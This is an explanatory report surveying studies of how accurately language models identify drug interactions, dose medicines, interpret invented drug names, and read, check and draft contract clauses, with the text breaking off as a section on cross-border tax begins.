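In *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models*, Blotske, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested three older models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 70B and MedGemma 27B (a medical model from Google), on progressively longer lists of medicines. They wrote 750 scenarios with grades from Lexicomp's database, and three clinical pharmacists reviewed each one. In one task, the models had to say which of two medicines interacted with a third, and they were right 82–87% of the time. In another, they had to find the single interacting pair in a list of four to six medicines. Llama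 succeeded in 68.6% of cases, GPT-4o-mini in 71.3% and MedGemma in 80.0%. When the pair was one that patients should avoid altogether, the models missed it in 24–30% of cases according to the paper's discussion, or about 20–26% according to its results.

Blotske and colleagues conclude that performance falls as medicine lists grow. Their study is good evidence that these models often failed on lists of ordinary length, but weak evidence that the length itself caused the failures. The models' scores fell, but so did the chance of a lucky guess, from 50% with two candidates to between 7% and 17% with a list. If a model either knows the answer or guesses at random, with a 10% chance of success on the lists, GPT-4o-mini would have known 73% of the answers in the three-drug task and 68% in the lists, while MedGemma would have improved from 70% to 78%.

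### Why the results differ

In three tests within five weeks, GPT-5 found 98%, 95% and about 70% of the drug interactions researchers were looking for. Differences between the tests explain much of that spread.

| Test | Patients | What the model had to do | Reference | Interactions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tayeb and colleagues: GPT-5, October 2025 | 500 invented dental patients | Give one grade per patient | Three oral surgeons | 98% of cases needing action | 43% of cases needing no action |
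| Lee and colleagues: GPT-5, October 2025 | 40 invented surgical patients, two runs | Describe the interactions and how to manage them | Lexicomp | 95% of answers complete | No data |
| Ceylan and colleagues: GPT-5, September 2025 | 101 real intensive-care patients | List only grades D and X | UpToDate | About 70% of grade D | 89% of alerts had a lower grade or none |
| Blotske and colleagues: three older models, published December 2025 | 250 lists of four to six medicines | Find the one interacting pair | Lexicomp's database and three pharmacists | 69–80% | No data |

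Differences between the patients are probably the main reason for the gap. Anaesthetic cases with two or three medicines have few pairs to check, and many of those pairs, such as sertraline with ibuprofen, appear in textbooks. Intensive-care patients take more medicines and less familiar ones. Lee and colleagues describe two earlier studies with an even wider gap. ChatGPT identified 39 of 40 common interactions in one, while GPT-3.5 found between 6% and 16% of the interactions that pharmacists had identified in hospital patients in the other.

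What counts as an error also depends on the reference. Lee and colleagues treated grade C as clinically significant, while Tayeb and colleagues grouped it with cases that needed no action. The same warning about a grade C interaction could count as a success in one test and a false alarm in the other. Some references are also poor. Blotske and colleagues found that DDI-Corpus, a large collection that other researchers have used to train and test models, lists warfarin and Coumadin as unrelated, although Coumadin is a brand of warfarin.

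All four tests asked directly about interactions. Patients often ask something else, such as what to take for a cough, and rely on the answer to account for their other medicines. *RxSafeBench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this with 1,380 consultations in which the patient's existing medicine came up in conversation. The model then chose among three treatments: a safe one, one that suited the illness but interacted with the existing medicine, and an irrelevant one. DeepSeek-R1 chose the safe treatment in 38% of cases and GPT-4 in 30%, compared with 33% expected from random guessing.

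Scores around or below chance suggest that the models tended to choose the treatment that matched the illness and ignored the conflict. They may also reflect errors in the answer key, since AI wrote the consultations, GPT-4 judged their quality, and a treatment counted as safe if the researchers' database listed no conflict. All the models were older, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots, but testing a model by asking whether two drugs interact will probably overstate how often it raises an interaction unprompted.

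The choice of model can matter as much as the patients, since DeepSeek-Chat and ChatGPT-5 performed differently on the same cases. *Improving Drug–Drug Interaction Detection in Surgical Inpatients* (Sivakumar, Singh Ajeet Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that Katana AI, a system built for healthcare, did better than ChatGPT and slightly better than pharmacists. Pharmacists miss interactions too, and they took 227 seconds per patient on average, compared with about 31 for ChatGPT.

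OpenAI has released several successors to GPT-5 since the autumn of 2025, and there is less evidence on the newer models. Isleyen and Aydemir (2026), in *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality*, tested ChatGPT 5.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Sonnet on 36 questions about medicines in oral surgery. The questions covered five subjects, including drug interactions. An average of about seven questions per subject is too few to measure an error rate of a few per cent.

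### Long lists and false alarms

A model that detects 95% of interactions is more likely to miss one when a patient takes many medicines. Ten medicines make 10 × 9 ÷ 2 = 45 pairs. Suppose that five of those pairs interact and that the model catches each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has about a 77% chance (0.95⁵) of catching all five, so almost one such patient in four would receive an answer that omits at least one real interaction.

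Errors are unlikely to be fully independent. A model that is wrong about which enzyme clears a medicine may miss several of that medicine's interactions. More patients would then get a complete answer than if errors were independent, but the incomplete answers would tend to omit several interactions. With a 95% detection rate for each pair, the chance of catching all five is between 75% and 95%, however the errors cluster.

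The other 40 pairs in the example are harmless. If the model leaves each of them unflagged 95% of the time, it will raise two false alarms on average, and a patient has a 13% chance of getting none (again assuming independent errors). Hospital patients may take more than ten medicines. Blotske and colleagues give average regimens of 7–15 medicines for inpatients and 4–7 for outpatients. Fifteen medicines make 105 pairs.

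A false alarm can do as much harm as a missed interaction if the patient acts on it. Someone who takes apixaban to prevent a stroke may stop taking it after a chatbot warns of an interaction that needs only monitoring, and the protection wears off within a day or two. A high-risk COVID-19 patient may refuse Paxlovid after a chatbot warns that it conflicts with another medicine, even if there is no conflict or a doctor could safely pause the other medicine for a few days.

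Doctors and pharmacists face a different danger, alert fatigue, in which frequent unnecessary warnings lead them to ignore important ones. In the dental test, ChatGPT-5 flagged 244 patients, of whom 49 needed action. A surgeon who had investigated four needless alerts for every useful one might well ignore the next one. The proportion of useful alerts also falls when serious interactions are rarer. If one patient in 100 needed action instead of one in ten, about 2% of the alerts would be useful, assuming the same sensitivity and specificity.

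### Patients with kidney disease or a transplant

The right dose of a medicine can depend on the patient's organs as well as on other medicines. The kidneys remove many drugs from the body, so when they work poorly, a drug can build up even at a normal dose, as verapamil does when ritonavir blocks the enzyme that breaks it down. *AI Chatbot Answers for Drug Dosing Adjustments According to Renal Function*, a 2026 study of older patients, notes that harmful reactions often result from overdosing and that impaired kidney function is a frequent cause. It also notes that few studies of AI in healthcare use data from real patients.

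*User Beware* (Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues, 2026) found that language models gave inaccurate and inconsistent dosing recommendations for patients with kidney impairment. The paper is a case series, which examines a few selected patients in detail, so it can show that such errors occur in realistic cases but not how often.

Average scores may also hide poor performance in cases where guidelines leave room for judgement. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) warn that models with similar overall accuracy can perform differently in these cases. They wrote 100 cases of chronic kidney disease across the range of severity and gave each to four models three times. In 75 cases the patient lacked a medicine that protects the kidneys, and the other 25 were decoys. Decoys expose a model that finds a fault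 in every prescription, which the 40 anaesthetic cases could not do.

Transplant patients take tacrolimus to stop the immune system from attacking the new organ. Too little can lead to rejection, and too much can damage the kidneys. The enzymes CYP3A4 and CYP3A5 break tacrolimus down, and many other medicines change its level by affecting these enzymes. *A multifactorial approach to tacrolimus therapeutic drug monitoring in complex liver transplantation* sorts these medicines by the action they require. It lists protease inhibitors, such as ritonavir, as drugs to avoid. Azole antifungals and rifamycins require a change in the tacrolimus dose on the day the patient starts them, while nifedipine, a blood-pressure medicine, requires monitoring. Foods rich in furanocoumarins, such as grapefruit, also raise the tacrolimus level, and an answer that considers only pairs of prescription medicines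 would miss them.

Restricting what a model may recommend is one way to reduce dosing errors. In *Protocol-constrained AI enhances tacrolimus dosing accuracy in kidney transplant care*, Bizer, Garcia Valencia and colleagues (2026) built a GPT-4 tool that follows a hospital's written dosing protocol and tested it on 300 simulated scenarios. They report that the constraint improved accuracy. They measured accuracy as agreement with the protocol, so the result does not show that patients would do better, and the tool would be of little help to patients whose situations the protocol does not cover.

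Models also have trouble with complex prescriptions in other specialties. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (2026) tested five models on questions from a Chinese competition for pharmacists. All five were good at spotting an unsuitable dosage form or route, such as a tablet in place of an injection, because fixed rules cover most of these errors. They did worse on complex prescriptions for children and cancer patients, and their omission rates were generally high. The Chinese models did better than ChatGPT, with Kimi first and DeepSeek second, but that ranking may not hold elsewhere because the questions were Chinese.

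### Guessing from a drug's name

In the World Health Organization's naming system, medicines of the same class usually share an ending, such as "-cillin" for antibiotics related to penicillin. *What's in a Name?* (Mo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models rely on these endings instead of knowledge about the particular drug.

The researchers started with 655 parts of drug names, mostly endings, from a list by the American Medical Association. For each part, they took a real drug, such as ampicillin, and invented two words. One joined a meaningless stem to the real ending ("dimicillin"), and the other joined the same stem to a meaningless ending ("dimiglimto"). They then asked ten models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, what each word was. The four possible answers included "non-existent drug" and the definition that matched the ending. They also asked questions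 as a patient might, such as whether the drug was effective for a certain condition. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether each reply treated the drug as real, and it agreed with human annotators on 92% of a sample of 300.

Models accepted invented drug names more readily when they had a real drug ending, such as "-cillin". They described "dimicillin" as an antibiotic for bacterial infections, and some even accepted "tablecillin". In the multiple-choice test, larger models relied on the ending more than small ones. When the models reasoned step by step, they were generally more cautious about the invented drugs but also slightly less likely to recognise real ones. Two small medical models, Meditron3 and HuatuoGPT, did worst on the patient-style questions and often treated even the meaningless words as medicines.

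The same shortcut could affect answers about real drugs, so Mo and colleagues devised a score for how much a model relies on the ending. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the right definition, or to treating the drug as real. The score is:

(*p* for invented stem with real ending − *p* for meaningless word) ÷ (*p* for real drug − *p* for meaningless word)

Suppose a model gives the right definition of ampicillin a probability of 0.9 for the real name, 0.7 for the invented name "dimicillin" and 0.1 for "dimiglimto". The score is (0.7 − 0.1) ÷ (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.75, so the ending alone accounts for three-quarters of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin. The researchers averaged the score over ten invented versions of each name. They calculated a similar score for the stem and attributed the rest to recognition of the whole name.

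The researchers applied the method to 653 drugs and three models with about 7 billion parameters each. On the multiple-choice questions, OLMo 3 relied mainly on the ending of the name for 120 drugs and on the whole name for 115. The corresponding counts were 206 and 157 for Qwen 2.5, and 204 and 152 for Meditron3. For most of the remaining drugs, the models did not reliably distinguish the real name from a meaningless one. OLMo's training text is public, so the researchers could count how often each drug appears in it. OLMo tended to rely more on the ending for rarer drugs, but the correlation was weak (−0.21).

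When asked about antazoline, an antihistamine, OLMo described the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant whose name has the same ending. Antazoline's score was 2.27, and a score above 1 means that the model responded more strongly to invented names with that ending than to the real drug. Of 70 sampled replies that treated an invented drug as real, 79% contained facts that belonged to real drugs. Most such replies expressed no doubt, and when the researchers asked for explanations, the models rarely mentioned the ending.

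Mo and colleagues did not test questions about interactions, but the shortcut would be risky there because drugs in the same class can interact differently. Pravastatin, unlike simvastatin, hardly depends on the enzyme CYP3A4, so a model that reasoned from "-statin" alone could miss a dangerous interaction or raise a false alarm.

Calculating the score requires a model's probabilities, which the makers of most leading chatbots do not provide, so it is unknown how much the largest models rely on endings. Even in small models the effect was uneven. The researchers attached ten different stems to each ending, and few endings misled the models every time. Pharmacists also infer a drug's class from its name, and the inference is often correct. The mistake is stating the inference as fact and filling in details from another drug.

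Models have also accepted names with no pharmaceutical ending. According to Mo and colleagues, *Drug or Pokémon?* (Henry, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models mistook the names of Pokémon characters in medication lists for real drugs.

Brand names cause a related problem because they may not reveal the active ingredient, which determines the interaction. *RxScribe Bench* (2026) tested four recent models on prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics, including their ability to work out ingredients that the prescriptions did not state. Each model made about 600 readings. GPT-5.6 produced 600 fabrications about medicines, Claude Opus 5 549, Gemini 3.1 Pro 530 and Muse Spark 1.2 446, or roughly one per reading. The models more often invented an ingredient for a medicine on the prescription than made up a whole medicine. An interaction check using an invented ingredient would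 start from the wrong drug, however good the model's knowledge of interactions.

### Herbal products, new drugs and rare combinations

Ingredients are harder to account for in herbal products. One plant can contain dozens of active substances, in amounts that vary between brands, and clinical trials cover few of the possible combinations with medicines. Some interactions are well established. For example, St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood, makes the liver produce more CYP3A4 and can weaken contraceptive pills and tacrolimus. For many other herbs, reference works contain only case reports or laboratory results.

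Models can get an interaction wrong because they have misidentified a medicine's ingredients. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) found that models rely too heavily on the names of Chinese medicines when identifying their ingredients. This is like guessing that a drug is a penicillin because its name ends in "-cillin", but less reliable, since no international system governs the names of Chinese medicines. The finding is about ingredients, so it does not give an error rate for herb–drug interactions.

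New medicines have few recorded interactions. Manufacturers test the ones they consider most likely before approval, and others emerge once patients with several illnesses start taking the drug. Researchers also try to predict interactions for drugs that have none on record, which they call the "cold-start" problem, and *ColdDDI* (2026) is a benchmark for it. These predictions can help researchers decide what to study next, but a chatbot that presents one as an established interaction is hallucinating, even if later research confirms it.

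Some errors concern drugs that are well documented but unfamiliar in much of the world. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* tested five models on questions about HIV treatment. ChatGPT answered that patients could take ainovirine, a medicine used in China, with or without food, but the official instructions require an empty stomach. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, advised a gap of two hours between rilpivirine and an antacid, and the researchers marked this as wrong because guidelines require four. US product information allows an antacid two hours before rilpivirine but requires a wait of four hours after it, so Doubao's advice was right only if the antacid came first. Someone who took rilpivirine first and the antacid two hours later could absorb too little of the HIV medicine.

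Good general knowledge does not prevent such mistakes. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, published in July 2026, found that models performed satisfactorily on China's licensing examination for pharmacists, but several invented drug names, doses or side effects when a question was obscure or detailed.

Rare combinations are harder still because most interaction checkers compare medicines two at a time, and some dangers involve three. A diuretic, an ACE inhibitor for blood pressure and ibuprofen each affect the kidneys in a different way, and together they can cause sudden kidney failure in a vulnerable patient. Doctors know this combination well, but ten medicines make 120 groups of three, and nobody has studied most of them.

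Incomplete references also make AI errors harder to count. A checker may list no interaction because research found the combination safe or because nobody has studied it. Checkers sometimes disagree even about well-known pairs. Ceylan and colleagues therefore describe UpToDate as a comparator, not a definitive standard, and some of the 349 alerts for which it listed nothing could be real interactions. A patient cannot tell which ones by how confident the chatbot sounds or by the lack of a checker entry.

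## How often do AI systems misread or misdraft contract clauses?

Language models make many mistakes on questions about contracts, even though these should be easier than questions about medicines because the user can usually supply the whole text the answer depends on. In a 2026 test on 510 commercial contracts, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 missed about 12% of the clauses that were present and wrongly reported about 12% of the absent ones as present. In September 2026, the newer GPT-6 Astra misjudged 18% of a set of statements about confidentiality agreements.

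An AI system may have to find, interpret or draft a contract clause. Skill at one task is weak evidence of skill at the others, so each needs its own test. Invented court cases, the best-known legal hallucinations, are a separate problem that arises mostly in legal research.

### A summary that drops an exception

Suppose a company pays a software supplier $10,000 a month. Their contract caps the supplier's liability at twelve months' fees, or $120,000, except for breach of confidentiality. The company uploads the contract and asks a chatbot to summarise the liability terms. The chatbot replies that the supplier's liability cannot exceed twelve months' fees.

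The chatbot found the right clause and figure but omitted the carve-out. If the supplier leaks the company's confidential data and causes a $2 million loss, the cap does not apply and the company can claim the full amount. It would still have to prove the breach and the loss, and other terms might exclude some kinds of loss. But if the company trusted the summary, it would believe it could recover at most $120,000 and might settle for that.

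The same summary could lead the supplier to buy only $120,000 of insurance against an unlimited liability. Conversely, if the contract had a flat cap and the chatbot added a confidentiality exception because such exceptions are common, the company would expect $2 million but be entitled to only $120,000.

The original summary would pass a test of whether the model can find the liability clause, so catching the error requires a test that compares the summary with the full clause.

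### Four models on 510 contracts

*LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) measured how well AI systems find contract clauses and how accurately they state what those clauses say. It used *CUAD* (2021), a public collection of 510 commercial contracts that range from a few pages to well over a hundred. Specially trained law students, supervised by lawyers, had marked 41 types of clause in the contracts, including liability caps, renewal terms and bans on competing.

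Yadav and Gurugubelli gave four models the full text of each contract and asked them to return the wording for every clause type or report that the contract had none. Three runs produced 249,252 answers. A false acceptance means reporting a clause that the contract lacks, and a false rejection means missing one that it contains. When a model correctly reported a clause, an AI judge (Gemini 2.5 Flash) compared the model's version with the wording that the students had marked. Any substantive difference counted as a content error.

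| Model | False acceptance | False rejection | Content errors: numbers | Obligations and rights | Names and governing law | Dates and periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 4.5% | 67.5% | 67.3% | 36.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 11.6% | 70.3% | 64.8% | 44.3% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13.4% | 10.8% | 66.8% | 69.1% | 39.3% | 29.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.7% | 18.0% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% |

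*Results on 510 contracts, from Yadav and Gurugubelli. Content errors are a share of the clauses that the model found.*

Suppose a contract contains 15 of the 41 clause types, slightly more than the average of about 13 implied by the published rates, and lacks the other 26. At GPT-5.2's rates, it would make about three false acceptances (26 × 11.8%) and miss about two clauses (15 × 11.6%). Of the 13 present clauses it found, about seven would contain something the judge counted as wrong.

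Gemini 3 Flash missed the fewest clauses and made the most false acceptances, while Llama did the reverse. Llama also had the highest overall accuracy, 89.0%, but that figure overstates how well it finds clauses. About two-thirds of the questions concerned absent clauses, so a model that readily answers "not present" will usually be right. DeepSeek-Chat similarly scored well on dental patients because it rarely gave warnings. Llama missed 52.8% of the numeric clauses, which include liability caps and minimum purchases.

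Content errors affected 65–74% of the clauses about numbers and obligations but 29–35% of those about dates. A date is usually a single value that the model can copy. In an obligation, the model has to preserve who acts, whether they must or may, what triggers the duty and what the exceptions are. Among obligations and rights, error rates averaged over the four models ranged from 43% for the right to end a contract without cause to 89% for duties that continue after it ends.

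The most-favoured-nation clause, which entitles a buyer to any better terms the seller gives someone else, was near the lower end at 48%. A buyer paying $100 a unit who did not know about the clause would have no reason to ask for the $80 price a competitor pays.

Yadav and Gurugubelli attribute the errors on numbers partly to figures that are common in training text, such as caps of $5 million or $10 million. As evidence, they point out that models did badly on numeric clauses even though the instructions defined those clauses closely. They did not test this explanation directly. A simpler explanation is that caps often come with exceptions, so a model can copy the figure correctly and still get the clause wrong.

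### What the strict marking counts as an error

The judge accepted an answer only if the parties, duties, numbers, dates and exceptions all matched. An answer that left out the confidentiality exception therefore got the same mark as one with a made-up cap amount. That standard is sensible for advice that someone will rely on, but under it, a 70% error rate on numbers does not show that 70% of the numbers were false. The judge classified 62–71% of the content errors as problems of scope, meaning that the answer covered too much, too little or the wrong aspect of the clause.

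The judge saw the model's answer and the students' excerpt, but not the contract. Yadav and Gurugubelli had told the models to include exceptions and cross-references, so the judge could mark a model down for copying a genuine exception that was on another page and not in the excerpt. No human expert checked the judge's decisions, so the rates overstate plain fabrication by an unknown amount.

False acceptances can also involve real text. Under the instructions, for example, a clause that excludes certain kinds of damages without setting a maximum is usually not a liability cap. A model that reports such a clause as a cap misleads the reader, but it has misclassified a real clause rather than invented one.

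To show whether a model tends to leave things out or add them, Yadav and Gurugubelli devised a Risk Direction Index:

index = (% of content errors that add a condition − % that omit one) ÷ 100

GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 32B made content errors at almost the same rate, 51.8% and 52.1%, but their index scores had opposite signs. GPT-5.2 added a condition in 21.0% of its errors and scored +0.161, which implies that it omitted one in about 5%. Qwen omitted a condition in 23.7% and scored −0.202, which implies that it added one in about 3.5%. Llama scored −0.190, and Gemini 3 Flash was nearly balanced at −0.024. On this evidence, Qwen would be more likely than GPT-5.2 to drop the confidentiality exception from a summary and less likely to add an exception to a flat cap.

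Yadav and Gurugubelli consider additions the safer error where missing an obligation has serious consequences, because a reviewer can see an added condition and reject it. The index is better evidence about omissions than about inventions, because the judge could not look up an added condition in the contract. GPT-5.2's positive score may therefore partly reflect answers that were more thorough than the students' excerpts. In another experiment, a debate among AI agents removed many false acceptances but almost no content errors.

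All 510 contracts are in English and come from US commercial practice. They have been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on them, in which case errors could be more frequent on a private contract.

### Missed clauses and rare clauses

*ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models from around mid-2025 on 102 of the CUAD contracts. When a clause was present, GPT-4.1 wrongly answered "no related clause" 7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some small models that a firm could run on its own computers did much worse. A compressed version of Qwen3 8B missed 31% of the clauses.

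A model can achieve a low miss rate by nearly always reporting a clause. Gemma 3 4B never answered "no related clause" when there was one, but its overall score was among the lowest. The published scores imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro reported a clause in nearly half of the questions where the contract had none, compared with about a fifth for GPT-4.1.

Judging by the scores, GPT-4.1 also returned the complete wording of only about 69% of the clauses. It returned nothing for 7%, and for roughly a quarter it left out part of the clause or chose the wrong passage. An incomplete or wrong passage can be worse for a reader than a blank answer, which might prompt a search.

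Liu and colleagues compared results by clause type for two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4.1 mini scored about 0.9 out of 1 on common, simple items such as the governing law. Both models scored near zero on uncapped liability, joint ownership of intellectual property and the notice needed to stop a contract from renewing.

CUAD's definition of uncapped liability covers a cap that does not apply to one kind of breach, such as a breach of confidentiality. The exception worth $1.88 million to the software customer therefore belongs to one of the types on which these models did worst. Such clauses can decide a dispute. The models may have noticed some of them despite near-zero scores, because Liu and colleagues counted an incomplete extract as a miss, and rare types supply few examples.

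GPT-5.2's 12% miss rate in LegalHalluLens and GPT-4.1's 7% in ContractEval do not show that newer models miss more, because the two tests used different instructions and different sets of contracts.

### Newer models on simpler questions

The most recent large comparison, *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, September 2026), tested ten systems on 123 confidentiality agreements from the ContractNLI collection. For each agreement, a system had to decide whether the text supported, contradicted or did not mention each of 17 statements, for example that the recipient may copy the information.

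Gemini 3.1 Pro judged 83.2% of the statements correctly, GPT-5.6 Terra 82.6%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 82.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 82.4% and GPT-6 Astra 81.8%. At these rates, a user who asked about all 17 statements for an agreement would get about three wrong answers.

Surprisingly, five models from three companies, including one as capable as GPT-6 Astra, scored within 1.4 percentage points of one another. The models may share a weakness, but a careful lawyer might also prefer the model's answer to the reference answer in some of the cases counted as errors. The study includes no human score that could settle the question. The 18% is therefore best read as how often the models disagreed with the reference answers, and the true error rate could be lower.

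Repeating a question did little to improve accuracy. Zhang and colleagues chose one statement for each of 93 agreements and asked four of the systems about it twelve times each, varying which other statements were visible and which answers they requested. Claude Sonnet 5 gave the same answer all twelve times for 76 of the 93 statements, but six of those answers were wrong. Taking the majority of three answers changed each system's accuracy by about one percentage point at most, sometimes for the worse.

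Sonnet 5 did worst when the agreement contradicted the statement. It was right 66% of the time in those cases, compared with 85% when the agreement did not mention the subject. Such contradictions arise when a user asks it to confirm a mistaken belief about the agreement, such as that they may keep copies. But the sample contained only 13 contradictions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

These questions were easier than many real ones because each agreement contained everything the model needed. Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, included side letters in its *Contract Intelligence Benchmark*. These are short agreements that rely on a main contract for some of their terms. When the main contract was not provided, models sometimes made plausible claims about it, while lawyers pointed out that the information was missing. The same error can occur when someone uploads an amendment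 without the original agreement.

Another vendor, LegalOn, compared its own product with general-purpose models. In *The Contract Review Benchmark 2026* (LegalOn, 2026), an AI judge chose the better of two reviews without knowing which system had written which, then repeated the comparison in reverse order. *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t* (Lewis, 2026), by LegalOn's chief executive, reports 3,282 comparisons involving 11 models. The company presents the results as evidence that general-purpose models fail at contract review. Blind judging and reversed order reduce some kinds of bias, but the benchmark is not independent, because LegalOn designed it and entered its own product. A preference for one review over another also doesn't give an error rate for either.

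### Planted contradictions and final proofreading

A model can find and restate a clause without detecting that the contract contradicts itself. *Better Call CLAUSE* (Roy Choudhury, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models detect such problems, using more than 7,500 altered versions of contracts from CUAD and ContractNLI, with flaws written by an AI model. Some flaws conflicted with another part of the same contract, as when one clause requires 30 days' notice and another 60. Others conflicted with US law. The flaws included omissions, ambiguous wording, misused terms and broken cross-references.

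In the simplest task, four models had to say whether a document contained a discrepancy. On the CUAD contracts, Gemini 2.5 Flash caught more than 90% of the flawed versions, but only about 49% of the documents it flagged were flawed. Its overall accuracy was about 48%, no better than random guessing. These figures imply that it also flagged about 95% of the unaltered contracts, so its warnings did not help a reader tell which contracts were flawed.

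The models also had to locate each flaw, explain it and name any law it conflicted with. AI judges rated their explanations about 4 out of 5 for clarity, but usually between 1.4 and 2.6 for completeness. Gemini 2.5 Flash did best at naming the law, but was right less than 14% of the time.

The benchmark warrants caution. Real contracts contain mistakes, so some of the flaws reported in unaltered documents may have been real. One legal expert approved the categories of flaw, but the three people who checked a quarter of the examples were language-technology researchers. The models are also old; the other three were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B.

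*ContractScrub* (Bang, Fielding and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent test of "scrubbing", the final proofreading of a contract before signature. Experienced lawyers wrote contracts that deliberately contained misused defined terms, wrong references and inconsistent language. Such errors can change a contract's effect. For example, if someone renumbers the clauses and forgets to update "except as set out in clause 11.4", the exception to a liability cap may point to a clause about delivery dates.

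Only one model in the August 2026 study found 75% of the errors, averaged across the categories. In the workshop version of *ContractScrub*, only one model exceeded 60%. *Thomson*, a technical report from the information company Thomson Reuters (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), gives scores on the same benchmark of 65.4% for GPT-5.4, 61.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 59.6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 51.1% for Claude Sonnet 5.

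Several of the same people worked on both the benchmark and Thomson Reuters' own model. That model scored 56.3%, behind three competitors, so they probably didn't build the test to favor it. A larger problem is that the headline measure counts the errors a model finds but not its false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Flash's results on the planted contradictions show how much this measure can leave out.

A model's score at answering questions about a contract is a poor guide to how well it will check one for mistakes. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored less than four percentage points below Gemini 3.1 Pro on the simpler task of judging statements about confidentiality agreements, but 23 points below it on ContractScrub, which tests proofreading.

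### Clauses that local law makes void

LegalHalluLens and ContractEval compare answers only with the text of the contract, so they would mark a faithful summary of a void clause as correct. For example, a German employer's standard terms might provide that all claims lapse unless the employee raises them within three months. In contracts made since 2015, German courts treat such a clause as void in full if it does not exempt the statutory minimum wage. An employee who read a faithful summary of the clause might abandon a valid four-month-old overtime claim.

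*LLMs for Clause Rectification in German Employment Contracts* (Wardas, 2026) tested whether models can identify invalid clauses and repair them with as few changes as possible. It compared GPT-4.1 with four models that reason step by step before answering: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. The reasoning models were better at repairing clauses but notably less precise at classifying them, so Wardas recommends using separate models for detection and repair.

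GPT-5 rewrote clauses far more than Claude Opus 4.1 or DeepSeek did, although its versions were about as legally effective. Each unnecessary change may alter a point the parties had already settled, and someone has to read them all. For example, an employer who asked for a minimum-wage exemption might receive a clause that also changes the deadline.

### Drafting new clauses

The usual fault in a drafted clause is an omission, so a clause can be dangerous without containing a false statement. In *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency*, Narayanan and Singh (2026) asked four small, cheap models to write 22 types of clause, including liability caps, indemnities and privacy terms. They combined each type with 34 ways drafting can fail, such as a missing exception or the wrong jurisdiction, and with three settings (contracts between businesses, with consumers and with governments), which made 2,244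 prompts for each model. Some attempts failed, mostly by Qwen, which left 8,869 clauses to score.

Narayanan and Singh had three AI models grade each clause from 1 (ready for use) to 5 (highly dangerous) on nine qualities, including legal soundness, completeness and clarity. The final grade was the worst of the nine. A clause that scored 1 on eight qualities and 4 on legal soundness would therefore get a 4, although its average is 1.3. This suits contracts because good grammar cannot make up for an unenforceable term.

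| Model | Ready for use (grade 1) | Problematic or dangerous (grades 4–5) | Grades 4–5 in consumer contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% | 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% | 29.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% | 31.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% | 32.9% |

*Grades for drafted clauses, from Narayanan and Singh.*

Overall, 23% of the clauses received grade 4, and only seven received grade 5. Another 36% received grade 3 for ambiguous or risky wording. Consumer contracts did worst, partly because the models wrote broad disclaimers and let the business change terms on its own, which consumer law may not allow.

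Some faults are easy to see. Qwen wrote that "disputes shall be resolved appropriately between the parties", without naming a court, a governing law or a procedure. GPT-5.4 Nano, the best of the four, made a subtler mistake when it limited a provider's liability to the fees paid but left out exceptions for breach of confidentiality, fraud and infringement of intellectual property.

Whether the missing confidentiality exception is a mistake depends on the client. The software customer in the earlier example would want the exception, while the supplier would prefer to leave it out. A general instruction to write a liability clause does not specify whose interests to protect. The fraud exception is different because many legal systems do not let a party limit liability for its own fraud.

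Because Narayanan and Singh aimed every prompt at a known weakness, the percentages do not predict how often an ordinary request will produce a bad clause. They also did not tie the grading to any one country's law. People reviewed about 10% of the results, but AI models did most of the grading, including Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was also one of the models tested. It still came last for dangerous clauses, so any bias towards its own work cannot have been large.

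Omissions are also common when models review a contract instead of drafting one. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026), a report on a small model for Japanese law, tested this on template contracts from the Japanese government. Claude Opus raised 47.5% of the points on a checklist drawn from commentary on the contracts, and the freely downloadable models raised between 17% and 27%. The checklist emphasised consequences for start-ups, such as effects on a later sale or stock-market listing, which a reviewer could leave out despite reading every clause correctly. The low scores therefore reflect omissions more than misreading, but a founder who relied on such a review would still not learn of the consequences it left out.

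Negotiators also have to judge which omissions matter. The law firm Crosby and the data company micro1 built RedlineBench, a test in which models propose edits to a software contract over several rounds and are graded against lawyers' answers. GPT-5.5 narrowly came first. All the models had trouble deciding which issues were most important, so a user might receive a long list of sensible edits in which uncapped liability gets no more attention than the format of a notice.

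## How far can AI answers about cross-border tax be trusted?

Too little direct evidence exists to say how often AI models get cross-border tax questions wrong. Few tests cover tax treaties, and the main benchmarks for tax and for comparing countries' laws give no error rate for treaty questions. In related tests, recent models did well on short questions with one settled answer. They made more mistakes when they had to apply rules to a person's circumstances, account for a recent change or calculate a final amount, and treaty questions often involve all three.

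### A dividend of $100,000

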